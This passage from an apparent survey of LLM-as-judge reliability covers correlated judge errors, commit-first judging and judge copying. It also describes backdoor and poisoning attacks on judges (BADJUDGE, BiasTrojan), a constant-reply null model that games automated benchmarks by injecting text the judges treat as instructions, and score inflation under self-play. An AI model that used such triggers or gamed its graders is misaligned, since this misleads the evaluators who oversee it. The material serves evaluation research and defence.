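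Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the cost of shared mistakes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. By the same formula, Zhou's three judges were worth about 1.8 independent votes on wrong answers. However, people also disagree about Kohli's questions, and the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been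 reasonable readings.

Zhou gives a mathematical reason to expect panels to fail. Suppose that some wrong answers look more plausible than others, and that every judge is more likely to accept the more plausible ones. Then making a wrong answer more plausible can't lower its chance of passing under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts, including majority and unanimous voting. The argument assumes that judges find the same things plausible, which seems only partly true, since Llama's false-positive rate rose much less than the others'.

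The results were even worse when Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges on the panel. The panel then accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the training, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

Another common precaution is to ask for a second opinion when judges disagree, but this can't catch a mistake they all make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges factual claims with a number or name changed. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. When the judges also saw a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. On a control set where the judges shared fewer mistakes, checking accepted claims against references lowered the false-positive rate by only 0.4 percentage points.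 References are therefore most useful when judges make the same mistakes, but someone has to supply the reference texts.

### Committing to an answer first

An evaluator without a reference answer can ask the judge to work out its own answer to the problem. Zhou found that just adding this instruction to the prompt helped little. When the judge could already see the candidate's answer, its false-positive rate was still 0.719.

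What worked was commit-first judging, in which the judge fixes its own answer before using the candidate's and accepts only a match:

1. The judge solves the problem and states its answer in a form that a program can read.
2. The evaluator compares that answer with the candidate's.
3. The candidate passes only if the two match.

On the 128-question subset, the false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrongly accepted answer, even though the candidate's answer was visible throughout. In a test on all 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Its false-positive rate was again about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate also fell, to 0.035.

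Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. A mathematical bound supports this. If the judge answers independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the judge's accuracy is measured on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. A rate of 0.719 shows that the judge was not solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

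The actual rate is usually well below the bound, because the judge and the candidate must also give the same wrong answer. This is unlikely when the answer can be any number, but more likely in a multiple-choice test, especially if both are prone to the same errors.

In the experiments with Gemma, the anchored judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on, so some of its advantage there may come from the extra reasoning. Still, the effect was very large. Judging the same answers from two inflated runs, Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong ones when anchored and at most 1% when it solved the problems first.

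The method also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment and rewarded only answers that matched the judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

How well commit-first judging works depends on the judge's ability. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for the best of 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B as judge. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

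### Gozel's test of ordinary evaluation software

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked whether evaluation software uses commit-first judging. The survey covered 27 judge configurations that eight popular frameworks supply as defaults or examples. Three were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer makes little sense, and none of the other 24 used the method. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, as in Zhou's unsuccessful prompt. All nine contain the same typo, so they seem to come from one original. Developers often modify such defaults, so the survey doesn't establish how companies judge their own systems.

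Gozel then tested one of these configurations, the G-Eval metric from the DeepEval framework, with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in batches of eight. After each batch, the program kept the two best-scoring solutions as the starting point for the next, until there were 96 solutions. Half the score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge. Separate tests, hidden from both the search and the judge, showed whether each solution was correct.

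A solution counted as wrongly favoured if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. Two of the tasks were so easy that no solution was wrongly favoured. The table shows the other two tasks, with two runs under each method.

| Task | Judging method | Wrongly favoured solutions, out of 96 | Final share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Shipped | 90 and 93 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
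| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Reading durations | Shipped | 37 and 41 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Reading durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.96 and 0.67 |

The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch at 2, so they should become (1, 3), while (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate. A correct program merges two intervals if the second starts no later than the first ends. The favoured program also merged them if the second started up to 1 after the first ended.

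Both rules merge (1, 2) with (2, 3): the correct rule compares 2 with 2, the faulty rule compares 2 with 3, and 2 is no greater than either. The correct rule keeps (1, 2) and (3, 4) separate because 3 is greater than 2, but the faulty rule compares 3 with 3, so the faulty program merges them and returns (1, 4). None of the visible tests included a case where the two rules gave different results.

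The judge noticed the faulty line. It pointed out that the program would merge (1, 2) with (3, 4), but described these as touching intervals and gave full marks. The misunderstanding is natural, since no whole number lies between 2 and 3. The gap appeared in the first batch, so Sonnet was probably making this mistake before selection had much effect, and the judge's approval then preserved it.

With commit-first judging, Opus wrote its own solution before scoring began. Its solution to the interval task was correct, so it no longer favoured the faulty program. On the other task, which was to read durations written as text, its solution accepted badly formed input that it should have rejected. The search then favoured programs that matched this solution. In one run, the final programs passed 67% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own solution, while scoring 0.99 with the evaluator.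 The ordinary judge had also favoured some wrong programs on this task, but both of its runs ended with correct ones.

Gozel concludes that the method moves the target from the candidate's answer to the judge's. The results support this, but the exact match between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The task had only three hidden tests, so any program that failed exactly one would have scored 67%. The other run finished well above the judge's score.

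### Testing the judge in advance

A more expensive judge is not always safer. In a single run on the interval task, Gozel replaced Opus with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the shipped configuration wrongly favoured only 4 of 96 solutions. The final programs were correct.

To find out why, Gozel asked both judges to solve each task three times and ran their solutions through the hidden tests. Haiku solved the interval task every time, and Opus solved it only once. Neither solved the duration task, where commit-first judging had done harm. The check took twelve calls per judge and cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

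The check clearly predicted the failure on the duration task but was less successful on the interval task. An evaluator who saw Opus solve the interval task once in three tries would not expect commit-first judging to work, yet it worked in both runs. If Opus's true success rate was one in three, the chance of a correct solution in both runs was one in nine. Either the result was lucky or three tries gave too low an estimate. More tries would help, as would having the judge commit to several solutions instead of one.

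The check also needs its own hidden tests. An evaluator who has these for every task could score the systems directly with them, so the check is most useful when the evaluator can write reliable tests for only a sample of tasks and has to rely on a judge for the rest.

A larger study, *No Free Labels* (2025), had already found the same weakness in judges that write their own reference answers. GPT-4o had to choose the more correct of two answers to questions on finance, mathematics and other subjects. The table shows its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

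| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The judge's own answers helped it a lot when they were right and seem to have hurt it when they were wrong, although it got few questions wrong and the margins of error are wide. This difference doesn't show in an average over all questions, because a judge that can answer most of them correctly will still appear to benefit.

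Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the link between solving and judging into a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference solves the problem privately and accepts answers that match its own. For questions with an unlimited number of possible answers, this gives

AUROC ≤ (1 + c) / 2

where c is the judge's chance of solving the problem. A judge that solves 93% of problems could therefore reach an AUROC of up to about 0.97. After self-play, Zhou's ordinary judge had the equivalent of 0.53, close to guessing, although it could solve 93% of the problems. Judges evidently don't always do the private solving that the formula assumes, and commit-first judging forces them to.

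Chen and colleagues also warn against setting c to a published benchmark score. Claude Sonnet scored 84% on a set of difficult science questions when they counted only the questions it finished, but 63% when they counted unfinished ones as failures.

The paper that proposed the screening test tried it on judges that decided whether to adopt changes to an AI agent's written instructions. Of two judges that failed the test, one approved a third of the harmful changes and the other approved half. A judge that passed approved none of them, but it rejected 44% of the useful changes, and the resulting agent did no better than one whose changes were accepted at random. The experiment had only two or three runs per condition, so it is stronger evidence for rejecting judges that fail the test than for trusting judges that pass.

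Gozel's evidence is also thin. It comes from four small tasks, one family of judges and one model writing the programs, and the judges wrongly favoured solutions on only two of the tasks. The main comparisons had two runs each. All four tasks failed a rule that Gozel had set in advance for choosing suitable tasks, but Gozel ran them anyway and reported this as a design error. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has a commercial interest in showing that such assessment is needed. Others can check the scores, because Gozel published the tasks, the hidden tests and a record of every solution, though not the search code or the prompts.

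### Tasks without a single correct answer

Commit-first judging works best when a program can compare two answers exactly. Exact comparison is easy for numbers, harder for code, and hardly possible for essays, since a good essay doesn't have to resemble the judge's own.

Reference answers have a similar limit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a correct reference helped judges with questions that had one answer. For news summaries, showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have treated acceptable differences from the reference as mistakes.

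When a question has a single answer, giving the judge a reference answer can correct the generosity that Zhou observed. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report that judges in three languages tended to give wrong answers too much credit, and that adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. The new verdicts generally agreed better with human verdicts.

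But whoever supplies the reference can then strongly influence the scores. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when judges marked physics answers against a deliberately false solution, their average error rose from 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%, and some correct answers received almost no marks. A wrong reference, like a judge's own mistaken answer, can penalise systems that answer correctly.

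For open-ended tasks, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but has not tried this. Committing first would stop a persuasive answer from influencing the criteria, but the judge could still write bad criteria, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when revising a security checklist.

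## Training, copying and reusing the judge itself

Rubrics, reference answers and commit-first judging do not change the judge's weights. Evaluators can also fine-tune the judge, which changes its weights by training it further on examples of the task. Each example usually contains a question, an answer, a rubric and the score the judge should give. The scores come from people or, more cheaply, from a stronger model.

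### What fine-tuning buys

The main attraction is that a small model can come close to a large one on a narrow task. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, a study in information retrieval (search), where a judge decides whether a document is relevant to a query. They used re-rankers, which are models trained to order search results, as judges and compared them with UMBRELA, a judge that prompts GPT-4o without extra training. The table shows how closely some of these judges agreed with human assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa, on five years of tests from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

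| Judge | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA (GPT-4o) | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.492 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| Rank1, 7 billion parameters | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.476 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.402 | 0.279 | 0.335 |
| monoT5, 220 million | 0.389 | 0.322 | 0.343 | 0.239 | 0.269 |

Meng and colleagues report that re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in around 40% to 50% of cases. They seem to count a case as a success if any one re-ranker did this well. Of the 30 agreement figures for individual re-rankers that answered "true" or "false", only three reach UMBRELA's. Still, Rank1 comes close, and an evaluator can run it on their own hardware.

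Training on one kind of material doesn't guarantee good results on another. The re-rankers were trained on an older document collection than the one used from 2021 onwards, and monoT5 did especially badly in 2022 and 2023. Rank1, which was also trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model, did better.

A trained judge is also something that people can build into other systems, imitate, or tamper with before the evaluator receives it.

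### When the judge also ranks the results

Ranking documents by relevance and judging their relevance are nearly the same task, so a developer with a good relevance judge has a reason to build it into the search system. But if the same model later grades that system, the score partly measures the model's consistency with its own judgments, a problem researchers call circularity.

For example, suppose that a search returns three documents, and that people and a model grade their relevance from 0 to 3:

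| Document | Human grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

A common score for ranked lists, NDCG, gives more weight to documents near the top. It starts with the sum

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i. The weights for the first three positions are therefore 1, 0.63 and 0.5. NDCG divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

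The model ranks the documents C, A, B. With the human grades, the weighted sum for this ranking is 0 + 3 × 0.63 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.89. The best order, A, B, C, would give 4.26, so the model's ranking scores 2.89 / 4.26 = 0.68. If the model grades its own ranking, the order matches its grades exactly and the score is 1. With the model's grades, the order that people consider best scores only 0.82. The evaluation can't reveal that C is irrelevant, because the ranker and the judge make the same mistake.

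Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found this kind of reversal in real data. They took the top 100 results of a BM25 keyword search for each query in the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests and had several language models re-rank them. They also built a "perfect" ranking from the human grades, then damaged it by swapping its top two results with its bottom two. The table shows NDCG over the first ten results for 2019.

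| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Perfect, with two pairs swapped | 0.713 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| By FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| By keyword search | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |

Both judges scored Gemini's ranking above the perfect one. In 2020, Gemini came third among the seven language-model rankers according to human grades, but first according to both judges.

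Self-grading can't explain most of the reversal, because the judges also scored FLAN-UL2, which is from another model family, above the perfect ranking. Using the same model as ranker and judge seems to add a smaller effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash led the next-best language-model ranker by 0.013 under human grades, by 0.019 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, and by 0.039 when it was also the judge.

The experiment is also somewhat circular, since the same human grades produced the perfect ranking and then scored it. A second group of people might have liked that ranking less. But search systems exist to serve people, so human grades are still the better standard.

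The judges' bias did not extend to AI-written text in general. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores for the perfect ranking didn't change significantly.

With the re-rankers that Meng and colleagues studied, using the judge's own model to re-rank documents can guarantee a perfect score. If the judge labels every document that scores above some threshold as relevant, and the search system sorts documents by the same model's scores, all the documents labeled relevant come first. In their experiments, judges gave the highest ratings to the re-ranker that used their own model, followed by re-rankers from the same model family.

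Developers can create this problem accidentally by choosing the best available model for both jobs. Somebody can also create it on purpose. Balog and colleagues describe how Clarke and Dietz examined a TREC competition entry that was built using a publicly known automatic judge. The entry ranked 5th in the automatic evaluation and 28th when people assessed it.

### How closely a judge can be copied

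Someone who doesn't have the judge can try to train a copy. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from four large models and trained much smaller ones to reproduce their judgments. The copier only needs to submit answers and read the scores, without seeing the judge's weights or training data. The table shows how often copies with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the original on one of the two question sets.

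| Judge | Same choice between two answers | Same score out of 10 | Score within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 36.1% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3% | 45.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.8% | 35.3% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 54.0% | 73.3% |

The paper's summary gives a scoring accuracy of up to 73.3%, but this counts any score within one point as correct. The copies were much better at choosing between two answers. The original judges' direct choices matched the order of their own scores only 88.7% of the time on average, so a copy trained on scores could hardly be expected to do much better than 87%.

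Copying also took few queries. With roughly 300, a copy of GPT-5.4 could match more than 70% of its choices between two answers. Sun and colleagues selected their queries carefully, but this helped only modestly. The copy matched 78.3% of GPT-5.4's choices with selected queries and 74.0% with random ones, when the rest of the method was unchanged. A simpler baseline did nearly as well as their method on DeepSeek V4 Pro (82.9%) but much worse on GPT-5.4 (42.3%).

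They tested three defences, and none worked well. A detector for unusual patterns of queries didn't flag their own queries. Altering the judge's outputs to make them harder to learn from only lowered a copy's pairwise accuracy from 80.3% to 80.1%. A hidden statistical watermark was clear in the judge's text but undetectable in the copies' text, perhaps because the copies learned mainly from scores, which leave little room for a watermark.

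A private copy weakens limits on queries to the original, because a submitter can use it to test any number of attempts unseen.

Even an inexact copy of a judge can help someone find wrong answers that the judge will accept. Suppose the judge and its copy each accept 10% of wrong answers, and the judge also accepts half of the wrong answers that the copy accepts. Someone who tests wrong answers on the copy and submits one it accepted has a 50% chance of success on the first official try, instead of 10%.

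How much the mistakes overlap in practice is uncertain. Sun and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary answers but did not report whether answers tuned to a copy also get inflated scores from the original. In the BITE experiments, answers tuned to one judge often did not score higher with another, but those judges were not copies of each other. The small judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b are closer to copies. Models trained to score well with these judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but only when the small judges reasoned before scoring.

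Copying a judge is deliberate, but many people have honest reasons to do it. Training a model to imitate a large judge is a standard way to get a cheaper one, so owning a copy is not evidence of cheating.

### Tampering with a judge's training

A more powerful attacker could corrupt the judge before the evaluator starts using it. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden rules that a model learns in training. When an answer contains a particular feature, called the trigger, a judge with a backdoor gives it the score the attacker wants. Otherwise, the judge behaves normally.

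The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge on 100,000 examples, a tenth of which they had tampered with. They also trained the model being scored to include the trigger in every answer. They tested three triggers at three levels of access, and the table shows the results for one trigger, a rare word. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Control over the judge's training | Realistic example | Average score | Answers given the top score |
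|---|---|---|---|
| Text of some examples | Posting on websites that developers collect | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1% |
| Text and labels | A dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | Distributing a corrupted model | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 94% |

The answers were poor, and GPT-4o-mini gave them about 1.6 on average. An attacker with full control could still raise the score from 1.4 to 4.6 by tampering with 1% of the training examples. The same approach could make the corrupted judge give the lowest score to nearly all of a rival's answers when they contained the trigger.

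The evidence for the weakest attack is thin. One of the three triggers raised scores by one point on the five-point scale, which Tong and colleagues describe as 20% inflation, but the other two slightly lowered them. The rise to 4.9 required the attacker to control the judge's weights, so it mainly concerns evaluators who download a judge from an untrusted source. But at the middle level of access, a trigger based on writing style raised the average score from 2.38 to 4.62, so a dishonest annotator might also do serious damage.

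Ordinary validation would not have caught the attack that raised the score to 4.9, because the corrupted judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 45.0% of ordinary answers, up from 42.5% before the tampering. Validation might have caught the attack based on writing style, which cut agreement to 23.8%.

Tong and colleagues tried three defences against the strongest attack:

- Showing the judge five worked examples reduced the share of top scores only from 94% to 75%.
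- Further training on clean data reduced it to 6%, but the evaluator needs data that are known to be clean.
- Averaging the judge's weights with those of another judge, fine-tuned from the same base model, reduced it to zero. The average score fell to 1.62, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers rose to 53.8%.

Averaging weights takes little compute, and some developers already do it to combine pointwise and pairwise skills in one judge. It worked here even though both judges were corrupted. But only someone with access to the weights can use it, and an attacker who expected it might design a backdoor that survives averaging.

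A judge can also become biased without a secret trigger. *BiasTrojan*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concentrated examples of two common biases in training data: deference to authority and the bandwagon effect (favouring what others seem to favour). A few hundred examples were enough to distort judges built from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The biases spread to other subjects and survived extensive further training, although such training had removed most of the backdoor in Tong and colleagues' experiment.

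Judges already had these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found a bandwagon bias rate of 43.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 8.8% for the newer o4-mini. Their authority bias rates were 28.2% and 5.6%.

This contamination can occur without an attacker, unlike a backdoor. *BiasTrojan* traces the biases to patterns that are common in pretraining data and that existing data-cleaning tools miss. The paper calls for audits that look for these patterns. An audit might find the biased examples, but could not easily show whether someone had planted them.

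### Judges that favour their own answers

Many judges are biased towards their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) gives a common explanation, which is that a judge tends to give higher scores to text it assigns a high probability, and its own writing is among the text it rates most probable.

But a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the answers. Each of the 20 then judged pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. The measure is

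β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often a judge chooses its own answer over a similar one in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it chooses a given answer over another when neither is its own. A positive β means that the judge favours itself.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers, choosing them 19.3% of the time compared with a baseline of 42.2% (β = −0.229). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

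More capable models were not reliably fairer. LongCat was the best of the 20 at recognising clearly better answers, getting 87% right. A β near zero doesn't prove that a judge is good, either. Llama-3.2-3B had a β of −0.001 but got only 51% of the clear cases right, about the same as guessing.

The measure doesn't fully isolate self-preference. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it should equal half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency, but not for style. If a judge favors long answers and writes them, β will be positive even if authorship itself doesn't affect its judgments. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate self-preference from a preference for related models.

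Apparent self-preference can also come from how researchers label answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested answers that models wrote from supplied documents, some of which contained a planted false claim. When an answer avoided the false claim, judges from the same model as the writer flagged the answer 4.3 percentage points less often than other judges did. The researchers attribute this difference to a mismatch rather than leniency, because their label covered only the planted claim while the judges checked the whole answer against the original documents.

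Yang and colleagues had four models compare answers on five separate criteria and took the majority verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Much of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than a fifth on average. Steering a judge's activations can also reduce the bias, but in the Llama experiment it also overturned many sound verdicts.

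### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model because of where that model's training data came from. Developers often train small "student" models on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a related model later judges the student, the score may be too high. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name.

Researchers trained copies of Mistral-7B, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3-70B. These teacher models then judged the students against each other. To measure leakage, the researchers compared each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. For example, if GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time with GPT-4o as judge but only 40% with Gemini as judge, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average.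 The same is true of Gemini's student, so the leakage score, the mean of the two students' figures, is 20%.

The actual score for these two teachers was 23.6%. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so leakage is not inevitable. The researchers also varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
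|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Banning models from judging themselves would therefore not be enough. Leakage was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate model, and even small amounts of synthetic data in the training mix could cause it.

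The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits from their teachers. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style.

Li and colleagues also tested ways to correct the judge's bias towards its students, using comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often the judge's mistakes favoured its students than their opponents. Before correction, the difference was 17.8 percentage points. Warning the judge about the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate labelled set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

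Real leaderboards provide less evidence. Li and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. These models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to rule out other causes.

### Which effects need intent

Someone has to plant backdoors like those Tong and colleagues built, and copying a judge is always deliberate, though often legitimate. But circularity, self-preference, preference leakage and bias from training data can arise even when nobody is trying to manipulate the scores. Keeping the ranker, the data source and the judge separate helps only if the models are not closely related.

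Developers can also exploit the accidental effects. A developer who knows which model will judge a benchmark could train on that model's answers, as Li and colleagues did in their experiment. This would look the same as ordinary training on synthetic data, which many developers use because it is cheap and works well. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders would struggle to find the connection, let alone show that the developer chose the data to raise a score.

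## Documented manipulation of benchmarks and leaderboards

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far as experiments. Companies, authors and AI agents have also inflated scores in real evaluations, or tried to, usually by simpler methods. In several of these cases, human votes or fixed tests determined the results instead of a language model.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

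Chatbot Arena relies on people's votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from university labs. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

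The operators, now called Arena, don't deny that companies tested models this way. They reply that their policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows. They also say they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI or OpenAI. But they promise that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was less clear. This fits Singh and colleagues' suspicion that only some providers knew about the option.

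### How much choosing the best score adds

Suppose a company submits N equally good versions of a model. Each score equals the true quality μ plus a random error, whose typical size is the standard error σ. The expected best score is then

E[best] = μ + m(N) · σ

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the effect when σ is 10 points.

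| Versions tested | m(N) | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

With ten equally good versions, the published score is about 15 points too high. A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar scores.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objects, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so on average two identical copies should differ by about 12 points and the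 higher score should be about 6 points too high.

Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain is genuine. If true quality varied as much as the random error, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each, the best of ten would score about 22 points above the group's average, with half of that gain due to quality and half to luck. Arena emphasises the gain in quality, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, a 38-point gap that chance is less likely to explain.

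The two sides disagree most about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues give conflicting figures from their simulations: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the results depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. The standard error of a version's score after n votes against evenly matched opponents is about 347 / √n, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good versions would then be about 14 points too high. With only 1,200 votes each, the standard error would be 10 points and the excess 22.5, so the excess depends heavily on how early the company chooses a version.

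The excess also shrinks after release, because new votes come from users who had no part in the selection. If a company picks a version after 2,000 votes and the model then collects 2,000 more, combining all the votes halves the excess. Arena plans to mark a score as provisional until a model has 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To test the effect of training on such data, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replies that Arena-Hard uses an automated judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result doesn't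 show how much Arena data would help on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show how much training on the right kind of prompt can raise an automated judge's scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, but Meta released a different version to the public. Meta's announcement disclosed this, but not prominently. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was publicly available.

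The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and had not interpreted their policy as they expected providers to. When they added the released version, it ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets.

Real voters preferred the experimental version's answers, but using its score to advertise a different model was misleading. Choosing the luckiest of 27 versions could not explain a fall of 30 places, so most of the difference probably came from the tuning.

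### A constant answer that topped automatic benchmarks

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. Automated judges scored its replies on three benchmarks. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, higher than any genuine model at the time, and scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

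The automated judges processed the constant text as part of their own instructions. AlpacaEval's length correction did not prevent this because the text did not win on length. The researchers wanted to expose the weakness, and no company is known to have used it to sell a model.

Evaluators have since moved to newer judges, and some give them narrower tasks. On HLE-Diamond, for example, the judge only decides whether an answer matches a reference. In 2025, GPT-4o still accepted some nearly empty answers as correct, but judges trained to resist such answers did much better. The null model's scores from the judges of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the judges that evaluators use now.

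### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

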